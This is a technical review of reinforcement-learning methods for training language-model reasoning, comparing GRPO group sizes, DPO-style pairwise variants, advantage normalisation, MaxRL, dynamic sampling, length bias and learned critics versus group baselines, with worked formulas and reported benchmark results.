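They trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on the MATH training set and, separately, on 7,500 competition problems from another collection. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on MATH only. Over ten passes through the data, training with groups of two used 150,000 responses, compared with 1.2 million for groups of sixteen. On five mathematics benchmarks, groups of two kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of sixteen, with 21% of the training time.

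That figure slightly overstates how well the small groups did, because it includes the accuracy the models had before training. Based on the published scores, groups of two achieved about 94% of the larger groups' improvement in average accuracy over all five runs, and 85% for the distilled model. Groups of two are still a very good tradeoff, although their accuracy was lower in 19 of 25 comparisons, mostly by less than two points.

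Pairs may work poorly on hard questions. If a policy succeeds 5% of the time, about 90% of its pairs are two failures and provide no training signal, while 44% of groups of sixteen are all failures. Wu and colleagues answer that, for the same total number of responses, many small groups are as likely to include a correct response as a few large ones, and more likely if the policy improves during training. That is right, but their experiment did not use the same total for both group sizes. Suppose a policy gets a question right 1% of the time throughout training. In ten passes, groups of two sample the question 20 times and have an 18% chance of producing at least one correct response, while groups of sixteen sample it 160 times and have an 80% chance.

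The largest drop in the results fits this worry. On AIME 2025, the share of problems that the distilled model solved at least once in 32 attempts was 56.4% after training with groups of sixteen and 46.8% with groups of two. I would not give this much weight, because the contest has only 30 problems and the 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH did better with groups of two (38.9%) than with groups of sixteen (34.2%).

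The runs being compared also differed in more than group size. To keep 512 responses in each batch, the runs with groups of two drew 256 questions at a time instead of 32, made an eighth as many updates and used eight times the learning rate. In a further test with groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16, the reward during training rose with the total number of responses, so extra responses help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Wu and colleagues also found groups of two effective for geometry problems with diagrams and for writing code.

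### The preference behind the reward

Vojnovic and Yun work out how GRPO ends up weighting different responses if training runs until the policy stops changing. They cover the two extremes of group size, ignoring clipping and treating each question separately.

In groups of two, the advantage is the sign of the reward difference, so the size of the difference has no effect. Training maximises the policy's chance of beating a response from its previous version, minus its chance of losing. In very large groups, training maximises the expected reward divided by the standard deviation of the previous policy's rewards, so the size of a difference matters. For example, if the possible rewards are 0, 0.9 and 1, the difference between 0.9 and 1 counts as much as the difference between 0 and 1 in a group of two, but only a tenth as much in a very large group.

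Their clearest results are for a question with only two possible answers, $a$ and $b$. Let $\gamma$ be the probability that $a$ beats $b$ minus the probability that $b$ beats $a$, and suppose $\gamma$ is positive. With groups of two, the final probability of $a$ is

$$\pi(a) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - c + \sqrt{(1-c)^2 + 4c\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}\right), \qquad c = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.04, DeepSeek's value, and the reference model gives the better answer, $a$, a probability of 10%. If $a$ always wins, the formula for groups of two raises its probability to 96%, and the corresponding formula for very large groups raises it to 99.9%. If $a$ wins only 60% of the time, as it might with an inconsistent judge, the formula for groups of two still raises its probability to 82%.

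The standard objective for learning from human preferences, which is also DPO's starting point, depends on the size of the reward. With the same $\beta$ and reference model, a reward lead of 1 makes $a$ practically certain, but a lead of 0.1 gives it a probability of only 58%. GRPO with groups of two gives 96% in both cases. According to Vojnovic and Yun, GRPO would come close to the standard objective if it didn't divide by the standard deviation and used a different form of the KL penalty.

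### Methods that combine the two

DPO normally uses one pair per question, even when the dataset holds many responses. *GroupDPO* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) averages the DPO loss over every pair of a better and a worse response, so two right and six wrong responses give 12 comparisons instead of one. The expected gradient is the same as for a randomly chosen pair, but averaging removes the noise from choosing a pair at random.

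The practical obstacle is memory. Each response's weight depends on all the others, so a simple implementation has to store the intermediate calculations for the whole group at once. Leng and colleagues first run the model without storing these calculations to find the weights. They then treat the weights as constants and process the responses one at a time, which gives the same gradient.

The training used stored responses from several models, and a reward model picked the better and worse ones. Using all pairs instead of single pairs raised the average over 15 benchmarks from 48.5 to 52.0 for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model and from 56.5 to 59.6 for a 32-billion-parameter one. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model did slightly worse, scoring 31.8 with all pairs and 32.8 with single pairs. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the benefit levelled off beyond eight responses per question.

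A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on fresh responses to mathematics problems checked against an answer key, averaged 45.7 with single pairs and 46.6 with all pairs. Three other ways of contrasting the whole group scored between 47.3 and 47.6. These results support using more of the group within DPO, but they do not show whether the DPO or GRPO family is better, because the comparisons did not include GRPO.

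The DPO loss depends only on a difference, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the worse one falls faster. Leng and colleagues therefore add an SFT term that raises the probability of the better responses. Several runs without this term improved at first and then collapsed.

In *AMIR-GRPO*, Yari and Koto (2026) go in the opposite direction and add a DPO-style term to GRPO, using pairs from within each group whose rewards differ by more than a set margin. They argue that GRPO loses information by compressing many pairwise preferences into a few advantages. The identity at the start of this section counts against that explanation, because the advantages already sum over every pair and the extra term uses the same rewards. The extra term does change the weighting, with more weight on pairs that the policy has not yet separated.

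Yari and Koto trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, with groups of eight responses. The reward combined correctness, format, and how well the model's stated confidence matched its accuracy, so two correct responses could receive different rewards and form a pair. Accuracy on GSM8K changed by only 0.2 points in either direction. It rose on other benchmarks, by 1.9 to 5.6 points on AMC 2023 and 0.2 to 0.6 on OlympiadBench. They also report that a model trained with the new method solved AMC problems that neither the original 3-billion-parameter model nor its GRPO version could solve in 16 attempts. The percentages they give correspond to three problems out of 34.

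ConSPO, from *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026), replaces GRPO's objective altogether. It scores a response by $\ell_i$, the average log-probability of its tokens, and sets each of the $k$ correct responses against all the wrong ones together:

$$J = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \tau\log\frac{e^{\ell_i/\tau}}{e^{\ell_i/\tau} + \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} e^{\ell_j/\tau}}$$

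The fraction is the correct response's share of the total. The push is stronger when this share is smaller, and more of the downward push goes to wrong responses that the model is more likely to produce. The full method also subtracts a small margin from each correct response's score. This margin grows early in training to keep the push from fading too soon.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | ConSPO |
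|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 33.5 | 40.0 | 44.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 47.7 | 55.1 | 57.5 |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | 38.8 | 49.1 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3 base, 4B | 18.4 | 30.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 12.9 | 27.4 | 29.2 |

The scores are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks, or four for the last model, using each method's best checkpoint. ConSPO beat GRPO on all five models. On the smallest distilled model, reverting to a plain gap between right and wrong responses lowered the score by 1.7 points, reverting to clipped ratios lowered it by 1.0, and removing the margin lowered it by 0.3.

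It is less clear that the gain comes from adapting to each pair. The experiments set $\tau$ to 10, which makes the weights within a group almost equal. For example, if two wrong responses have typical token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, their average log-probabilities differ by 0.29, so the likelier one gets only $e^{0.029}$ times the weight of the other, or 3% more. ConSPO changes the balance between questions much more. GRPO gives the same weight, 0.33, to a group with one correct response out of eight and a group with seven. Under ConSPO the weights are about 0.88 and 0.5, so part of its advantage may come from giving more weight to hard questions.

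## Which questions and responses count most

GRPO's formula divides by the standard deviation, which changes how much each question counts, and by length, which changes how much each token counts. In March 2025, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argued that both divisions distort training and proposed a version without them, called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). The case against dividing by length is fairly strong, but researchers still disagree about dividing by the standard deviation.

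### Hard, medium and easy questions

For rewards of 1 and 0, the standard deviation $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p = k/G$ is the share of correct responses. It peaks at 0.5 when half the responses are correct and shrinks as $p$ approaches 0 or 1, so dividing by it enlarges the advantages most on very hard and very easy questions.

| Success rate | Standard deviation | Correct, undivided | Wrong, undivided | Correct, divided | Wrong, divided |
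|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | +0.9 | −0.1 | +3.0 | −0.33 |
| 50% | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 90% | 0.3 | +0.1 | −0.9 | +0.33 | −3.0 |

The division doubles the advantages when 50% of the responses are correct and more than triples them when 10% or 90% are. The effect can be stronger in larger groups, where the split between correct and incorrect responses can be more uneven. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that when only one response is correct, leaving out the division shrinks the advantages nearly threefold in a group of 8 and up to tenfold in groups of 64 to 128.

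*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias, because very easy and very hard questions gain weight. *What Broke & Why* describes the advantages on such questions as larger than on evenly split ones, but that is true only of the rare response. At a 10% success rate, the one correct response in ten gets +3.0 and the other nine get −0.33, so the average size is 0.6, compared with 1.0 at a 50% success rate. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry*, prove that the sizes of the advantages in a group of $G$ responses with success rate $p$ add up to $2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is highest when half the responses are correct. They criticize GRPO for the opposite bias, concentrating on questions of medium difficulty and neglecting hard ones.

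Both complaints are correct, but they are based on different standards. GRPO's update for a question scales with the standard deviation of its rewards. Without the division by that standard deviation, the update would scale with its square. A question with a 10% success rate therefore gets 60% of the weight of one with a 50% success rate under GRPO (0.3 against 0.5), and 36% without the division (0.09 against 0.25). The division reduces the extra weight on medium-difficulty questions but doesn't eliminate it.

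### What each method maximises

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that choosing the advantages amounts to choosing what training maximises. Let $p$ now be the policy's true probability of answering a question correctly. With rewards of 1 and 0, this is also the expected reward, so plain REINFORCE follows the gradient of $p$, averaged over questions. GRPO divides that gradient by a standard deviation which, in a large group, is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. By the chain rule,

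$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta\, 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning discards the wrong responses and averages the log-probability gradients of the correct ones. The expected value of that average is

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{p} = \nabla_\theta \log p$$

This holds exactly if sampling continues until a correct response turns up, and approximately if the number of attempts is fixed.

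All three objectives rise with $p$, but they differ in how much a small gain in $p$ counts on different questions. The derivative with respect to $p$ measures this.

| Method | Objective | Derivative | At 1% | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain REINFORCE | $p$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 10 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Rejection sampling | $\log p$ | $1/p$ | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |

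Plain REINFORCE gives a one-percentage-point gain in success rate the same weight on every question. GRPO gives that gain more weight on very hard and very easy questions, and rejection sampling gives it far more weight on hard ones.

Raising $p$ by a point is also harder on some questions than on others. In the first section's toy policy, which has one parameter and a logistic function, $p$ changes with the parameter at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is slowest when $p$ is near 0 or 1. Multiplying this rate by each method's derivative gives updates of $p(1-p)$ for REINFORCE, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for GRPO and $1-p$ for rejection sampling. Only rejection sampling has its largest updates on the hardest questions.

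Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain success rate. The objectives all have the same solution when there is only one question, and a policy flexible enough to answer every question perfectly would maximise all three. They compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, which give similar classifiers if there is enough data. But training usually ends well before the policy has solved every question, so the weights still affect which questions the policy improves on and how fast.

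### Giving hard questions more weight

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the case for $\log p$. Supervised learning normally maximises the log-probability of the right answer, and the paper treats reinforcement learning as a workaround for cases where nobody can compute that quantity directly. Its method, MaxRL, changes one line of GRPO by dividing the centred reward by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation:

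$$A_i = \frac{R_i - m}{m}$$

When 10% of the responses to a question are correct, MaxRL gives each correct response +9 and each wrong one −1. When 90% are correct, a correct response gets +0.11 and a wrong one still gets −1. If no response is correct, MaxRL skips the question.

The mathematics rests on a series for the logarithm:

$$\log p = -\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^j}{j}$$

The term $(1-p)^j$ is the chance that $j$ responses all fail, or one minus pass@$j$, so raising $\log p$ means raising the sum of pass@1, half of pass@2, a third of pass@3, and so on. Plain REINFORCE keeps only the first term of this sum, while MaxRL with $G$ responses keeps the first $G-1$. MaxRL's weight on a gain in $p$ is $(1-(1-p)^{G-1})/p$. For a question with a 1% success rate and 16 responses, this is about 14, compared with 100 for $\log p$. Using more responses brings MaxRL closer to $\log p$ but only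 reduces noise in plain REINFORCE.

The first test used image classification, where standard training can maximise $\log p$ exactly. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched standard training, while REINFORCE made little progress from its low starting accuracy. The second test used a million mazes and a small model of 3 million parameters. MaxRL with 4 responses per maze beat RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 beat GRPO with 128.

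MaxRL's gains took longer to appear on a small, fixed dataset. When a 360-million-parameter model was trained on repeated passes through GSM8K, GRPO and RLOO peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but overtook them at about 30 passes and was still improving at 50.

The largest runs trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics questions, with 16 responses to each. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks, and GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to include a correct response equally often. These savings help only when a perfect checker can pick out the correct response, as in formal proofs. Users who want a single answer get only the improvement in pass@1, which is smaller. MaxRL also assumes that rewards are either 1 or 0.

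### Groups that give no signal

None of these weights matters if every response in a group gets the same reward. The chance that a group contains both correct and wrong responses is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

At a success rate of 10%, this is 18% for groups of two and 81% for groups of sixteen.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* applies the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times each. About 59% of groups of 4 would be unanimous, compared with 44% of groups of 8, 32% of groups of 16 and 17% of groups of 64. Llama never solved 4.0% of the problems and always solved 7.2%, so larger groups would rarely help with those.

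Unanimous groups also weaken the difficulty bias, because very hard and very easy questions produce many of them. In very large groups, questions with success rates below 10% or above 90% would receive 24.7% of the total update weight with the division and 13.9% without it. In a simulation with groups of eight, a common size, the shares were 17.0% and 14.3%, so the bias at that size is quite small.

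*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, proposes a remedy called dynamic sampling. The system samples a group of responses for each question, discards the unanimous groups, and draws more questions until the batch is full. Without this step, the number of useful groups shrinks as the policy learns to answer more of the questions correctly every time, and the updates become noisier. In DAPO's experiments, training with dynamic sampling reached the same performance in less time.

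The extra sampling can take a lot of computation. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports generating 3 to 9 times as many samples per batch. Some usable groups were wasted because the batch was already full, so the developers tried saving them for the next batch. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling made each step take over 25% longer to compute and held back accuracy after about step 75. The paper's explanation is that the filter can remove the correct responses to a question and leave only bad ones. That can't happen under DAPO's rule, which discards whole groups, so the result may reflect a different implementation.

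*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) objects that dynamic sampling pushes wrong responses down more than it pushes correct ones up. With groups of eight and a success rate of 10%, 48% of wrong responses are in groups with no correct response, where every advantage is zero. Discarding those groups nearly doubles the average size of a wrong response's advantage and barely changes that of a correct one. But the average grows only because the zeros are no longer counted. The advantages in each remaining group still add up to zero, and the group produces the same update as before.

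A more serious drawback is that dynamic sampling mostly drops the hardest questions instead of training the policy on them. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) therefore gives hard questions more samples, which raises the chance of finding a correct response. No weighting or sampling scheme helps if the policy can't produce one at all.

### Long and short responses

Suppose a group contains two wrong responses, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, each with an advantage of −0.58. GRPO divides each response's total by its length, so each token of the short response gets −0.0058 and each token of the long one gets −0.00058, a tenth of the penalty. For correct responses of these lengths, each token of the shorter one gets ten times the encouragement. Over many updates, this favours short correct responses and long wrong ones.

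Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum response length, so a token's weight in the update no longer depends on the length of its response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same length bias in all five open-source PPO implementations it examined, which divided by response length although PPO's formula does not. The paper suggests that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

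To compare the two methods, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH questions. At first, reward and response length rose together under both methods. When the reward began to level off, responses kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. Accuracy on five benchmarks was similar, so Dr. GRPO's shorter wrong responses mainly improved efficiency. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same difference in length.

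The best-known accuracy figures come from a separate run on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model. After 27 hours of Dr. GRPO on eight GPUs, it averaged 51.4% on the five benchmarks, up from the original model's 38.2% with its best prompt format. It scored 43.3% on AIME 2024. No matching run used standard GRPO, so the figures don't show how much the two corrections contributed.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the explanation with a different comparison. Fine-tuning on both correct and wrong responses produced longer outputs than fine-tuning only on correct ones.

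But length bias probably does not explain most of the growth in response length in DeepSeek's reasoning models. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also measured the responses of R1-Zero and the model it started from. Correct responses became about eight times as long, growing from an average of 621 characters to 4,965, and so did wrong ones, growing from 1,039 to 8,206. If length bias were the main cause, wrong responses should have grown much faster than correct ones. These averages leave out responses that hit the length limit, so they are not conclusive.

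### Should the standard deviation stay?

Dr. GRPO removed both divisions at once, so its results give little evidence about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation alone. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested that division separately and argue for keeping it.

A gradient gives the best direction only at the current parameters, so a large step is risky if the gradient changes quickly. Ge and colleagues prove that, for a given question, the rate of this change is at most proportional to the variance of the question's rewards. Training can therefore take larger steps on very easy and very hard questions, where the variance is low, and dividing by the standard deviation produces these larger steps. The proof assumes a simplified policy and one correct response per question. Their proof that GRPO learns faster also assumes that updates for different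 questions don't interfere. In their experiments, gradients for different questions were nearly independent at first but became more correlated during training.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained with three versions of the advantage, all of which subtracted the group mean. The table gives final accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Division | GSM8K, easier questions | GSM8K, harder questions | MATH, level 2 |
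|---|---|---|---|
| Group standard deviation | 97.2 | 87.1 | 58.3 |
| Batch standard deviation | 96.1 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| None | 95.1 | 84.2 | 54.1 |

All three used the learning rate that worked best without a division, so the tuning did not favour GRPO. The gap appeared only after about 100 steps, once the success rates on different questions had spread out.

The results for a 7-billion-parameter model were mixed. After training on harder MATH questions, the model scored about 6 points higher on AMC problems when advantages were divided by the group standard deviation than when they were not, but each method was run only once and the test was small. On a set where the model could already solve 68% of the questions, three runs per method gave 85.9% with the group standard deviation, 85.4% with the batch standard deviation and 86.1% with neither. These differences are too small to show which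 method is better. Ge and colleagues point out that in a mixed group of eight responses, the division multiplies advantages by between 2 and 3. It can therefore change the relative weight of two questions by a factor of 1.5 at most.

They got a slightly better result, 87.1%, by also choosing questions differently. Their program keeps a running estimate of each question's standard deviation and draws questions in proportion to it, so it rarely draws questions that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong.

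*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* also reports better results with the division, in a simulation of 6,000 artificial questions that each had their own single-parameter policy. After 150 steps, the average success rate on the quarter of questions that were hardest at the start was 99% with the division and 88% without it. However, the division makes every update at least twice as large, so some of the gap may come from faster learning in general. The simulation also left out transfer between questions, which is what makes training on one problem useful for another.

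The main argument against dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards is that it gives extra weight to questions the policy already answers correctly almost every time, as well as to hard ones. It can also magnify trivial differences between a judge's scores. In a group of two, for example, only the order of the rewards matters, however small the gap between them. The evidence for keeping the division is strongest when rewards are 1 or 0 and the training set still has many unsolved questions of varying difficulty.

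### Equal pushes for right and wrong

With or without the standard deviation, the positive advantages in a group have the same total size as the negative ones. Yu and colleagues argue that this symmetry limits exploration. They treat each complete response $b$ as a single choice with a score $h_b$, which the policy converts into a probability $\pi_b$. One update then changes the score by

$$\Delta h_b = \eta\,(A_b - C\,\pi_b)$$

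where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $C$ is the sum of all advantages in the group, and $A_b$ is zero for a response that was not in the sample. Under GRPO, $C$ is zero, so the scores of unsampled responses stay the same.

In the group of eight responses to "What is 17 × 24?", dividing the positive advantages by 10 makes $C$ −3.12. The score of every unsampled response then rises by $3.12\,\eta\,\pi_b$. This encourages exploration, but it favours responses that were already likely, whether or not they are correct. In a real network, responses share parameters, so an update changes the probabilities of unsampled responses even when $C$ is zero.

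Yu and colleagues tested the idea on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model. Multiplying the positive advantages by 10 made the policy's responses much less varied and lowered its pass@k at large k. Dividing them by 10 raised pass@k above GRPO's on all three benchmarks, but could make training unstable later.

They also changed how much easy and hard questions count. Dividing the advantages by $\sqrt{p}$ favours hard questions in much the same way as MaxRL, and dividing by $\sqrt{1-p}$ favours easy ones. Favouring easy questions gave the fastest learning early in training, while favouring hard ones worked better later. This fits MaxRL's slow start and late lead on GSM8K.

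Their proposed method, A-GRAE, combines both changes and adjusts them during training. Let $\omega$ be the average reward in the batch, which rises as the policy improves. The new advantage is

$$A_i' = \frac{A_i}{2}\left(\frac{\omega}{\sqrt{p}} + \frac{1-\omega}{\sqrt{1-p}}\right)$$

This moves the emphasis from easy questions to hard ones as $\omega$ rises. The method then multiplies positive advantages by $\min(\omega/\alpha, 1)$, where $\alpha$ is a constant, so correct responses count for less early on and reach their full weight later.

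| Method | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.4 | 96.3 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.5 | 95.0 | 10.3 | 46.7 |
| GRPO with A-GRAE | 78.3 | 96.5 | 11.3 | 56.7 |
| Dr. GRPO | 77.2 | 95.0 | 11.0 | 46.7 |
| Dr. GRPO with A-GRAE | 78.6 | 96.9 | 11.8 | 56.7 |
| W-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The ten-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems out of 30. With 256 attempts, W-REINFORCE, an earlier method that gives correct responses less weight throughout training, matched GRPO with A-GRAE on AIME 2025 and did slightly better on MATH. GRPO with A-GRAE did better in pass@1, by 1.7 points on MATH and 0.7 on AIME. When Yu and colleagues tested the two parts of A-GRAE separately, the shift from easy to hard questions mainly improved pass@1, and the reduced weight on correct responses mainly improved pass@k.

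## Group average or learned critic

All the variations in the last section still compare each response with its own group, as GRPO does. The group average takes almost no computation and contains no prediction errors, but it needs several responses to each question and gives every token in a response the same advantage. PPO's critic avoids both limits, but it takes up memory, needs extra training and makes some wrong predictions.

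### How a critic credits single tokens

Response 3 to "What is 17 × 24?" multiplied correctly and made its only mistake in the final addition, but GRPO gave all its tokens an advantage of −0.58. Suppose a critic had predicted the chance of a correct answer before and after each step. The predictions here are invented.

| Step | Before | After | Change | Final reward minus "before" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
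| 17 × 20 is 340 | 0.25 | 0.60 | +0.35 | −0.25 |
| 17 × 4 is 68 | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 | −0.60 |
| The sum is 398 | 0.90 | 0 (the reward) | −0.90 | −0.90 |

If the advantage is the change in the prediction, both correct steps get a positive advantage and only the addition gets a negative one. If it is the final reward minus the earlier prediction, the critic serves only as a baseline, and every step of this response gets a negative advantage. PPO normally blends the two using generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Its parameter λ ranges from 0, which gives the first definition, to 1, which gives the second. With λ at 0.5, the three steps get +0.28, −0.15 and −0.90.

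Using later predictions in place of the final reward is called bootstrapping, and it is only as good as the critic. If the critic also predicted 0.60 after the false product 350, training would encourage the mistake. More samples would not help, because the critic would make the same error in each one. At λ = 1, a bad critic adds noise but no bias, because its prediction is then only a baseline. It depends on the text so far and not on the next token, so it leaves the expected update unchanged.

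### GRPO's gradient as a U-statistic

Zhou and colleagues prove that GRPO's gradient is a U-statistic, which here means an average of some function over all pairs of samples. The sample variance is another example, because it equals half the squared difference between two samples, averaged over all pairs. For GRPO, the average is the pairwise form of the update from earlier in the report, without the division by the standard deviation.

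The U-statistic label is useful because statisticians have known since 1948 how to split the error of a U-statistic into uncorrelated parts. For a single question, one part is the error we would get if the baseline were the policy's true average reward, and it shrinks as $1/G$. The other part comes from estimating that average from a few responses, and it shrinks as $1/G^2$. As groups grow, GRPO therefore approaches a method with a perfect critic. In the limit, no other baseline that depends only on the question gives a smaller error.

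The "perfect critic" supplies the true success rate for every question, but only as one number for the whole response. The theorem doesn't cover a critic that revises its prediction token by token, and such a critic could do better.

The claim that no other baseline beats it also assumes that the squared size of a response's gradient is uncorrelated with its reward. The toy policy in the first section violates this assumption. When it is right three times in four, its wrong answers have much larger gradients than its right ones, which is why subtracting the average reward made its updates noisier. The results about the trained policy further assume that the gradient shrinks only as the policy nears its best possible performance, which rules out plateaus. The main analysis leaves out the division by the standard deviation, the KL penalty and repeated updates from the same samples, though a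 supplement extends parts of it to cover them.

Zhou and colleagues measured the error on 500 arithmetic questions, using a 0.5-billion-parameter model in three set-ups. With 8 responses per question, GRPO's error was already close to that of the perfect baseline, and with 32 or 64 the two errors were almost the same. Using no baseline gave the largest error every time.

### How many responses per question

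For a fixed number of responses, larger groups mean fewer questions. A follow-up from November 2026 by an overlapping team, Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, gives the exact mean squared error of the gradient for $P$ questions with $G$ responses each:

$$\text{error} = \frac{u_1}{P} + \frac{u_2}{PG} + \frac{u_3}{PG(G-1)}$$

Here $u_1$ measures how much the true gradient differs between questions, $u_2$ how much responses to one question would vary even with a perfect baseline, and $u_3$ the extra noise from estimating the baseline. If $PG$ stays fixed, the first term grows with the group size, the second doesn't change and the third shrinks. The total is smallest at

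$$G^* = 1 + \sqrt{u_3/u_1}$$

Zhou and colleagues had derived nearly the same rule, without the 1. They called the best group size universal because it depends on the data and the model but not on the number of responses or training steps. Their training runs support this only weakly. On GSM8K, groups of 32 did best at every checkpoint except the first, but most differences between group sizes were not statistically significant over five runs. On MATH, with one run per setting, the best size was 64 for 1,024 or 2,048 responses per update and 128 for 4,096.

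Gong and colleagues found that the best group size varies between datasets and during training. They estimate that at step 150 it is about 4 for converting numbers between bases, 18 for GSM8K and 24 for a set of competition problems. On GSM8K, they estimate that the error is only 4% above the minimum with groups of 8 and 10% above it with groups of 64, but 73% above it with groups of two. That would explain why Zhou and colleagues saw such small differences. On base conversion, however, groups of 64 have more than five times the minimum error.

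Gong and colleagues choose the size automatically by pausing training occasionally to draw a pilot sample and estimate the two quantities. Because $u_1$ is tiny compared with the noise in its estimate, the estimate can be near zero or negative, and the rule then gives an enormous group size. They therefore add a margin for uncertainty that penalises large groups. On average, this method came closer to the minimum error than two simpler estimators in 27 of 30 settings, and it added 7% to 10% to training time.

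An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way averaged 45.1% on ten mathematics benchmarks, compared with 44.5% for fixed groups of 64 and 44.2% for groups of 16. But groups of 32 averaged only 41.4%. A smooth trade-off can't produce that dip, so differences between runs are probably larger than the method's lead. The evidence is stronger on GSM8K and a set of synthetic tasks, where the method generally performed better over five runs.

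In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of dividing the same total number of responses among questions. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 128 questions with 8 responses each and on 64 questions with 16 each. The learning curves were similar, as were those for a second pair of runs with twice as many responses.

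They also varied the total number of responses per update, raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. From 512 to 8,192 responses, the model learned about equally well from each response, but this no longer held at 16,384. Because hardware generates text more efficiently in large batches, training reached its target up to 29% sooner. Without the learning rate adjustment, training with a batch twice as large took 67% more responses to reach the same accuracy.

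### When GRPO catches up with PPO

Batch size also affects whether a critic is worth having. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same objective and the same masking of mismatched tokens, so they differed mainly in how they calculated advantages.

The argument starts from the fact that a larger batch averages out noise but not bias. Wei and colleagues measure how well an update points along the true gradient by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. For a batch of $B$ responses,

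$$\text{expected alignment} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where $c$ is the alignment with unlimited samples and $\nu$ is the amount of noise. Bootstrapping from an imperfect critic usually lowers both. As an invented example, let $c$ be 0.8 and $\nu$ 400 for PPO, and let $c$ be 0.95 and $\nu$ 1,600 for GRPO. (GRPO's $c$ can be below 1 because dividing by the standard deviation reweights the questions.)

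| Responses per update | 128 | 1,000 | 2,526 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| GRPO | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.88 |

Setting the two expressions equal gives the batch size where the lines cross:

$$B^* = \frac{0.8^2 \times 1600 - 0.95^2 \times 400}{0.95^2 - 0.8^2} = \frac{663}{0.2625} \approx 2{,}526$$

If the critic is nearly unbiased, the denominator is close to zero and the crossing moves far to the right.

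Wei and colleagues checked the formula on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pendulum and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. Its typical error was 0.015 for the pendulum and 0.003 for the cheetah. On the cheetah task, GRPO's noise rose with the number of actions, from 144 for 5 actions to 4,032 for 200. They did not test this explanation on language models, where the optimiser and slightly outdated samples weaken the link between alignment and progress.

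The training runs used three degrees of bootstrapping, which differ in how much weight the final reward keeps at the first token of a long response. The table shows the batch size at and above which GRPO matched or outperformed PPO.

| Task | Heavy (under 0.01%) | Medium (14%) | Light (51%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 actions | Ahead from 4 | Ahead from 4 | Ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 actions | Ahead from 256 | Ahead from 1,024 | Ahead from 1,024 |
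| Pendulum, 200 actions | Ahead from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 | Level from 65,536 |
| Cheetah, 5 actions | Ahead from 16 | Ahead from 16 | Ahead from 16 |
| Cheetah, 25 actions | Ahead from 4,096 | Level from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| Cheetah, 200 actions | Level from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |
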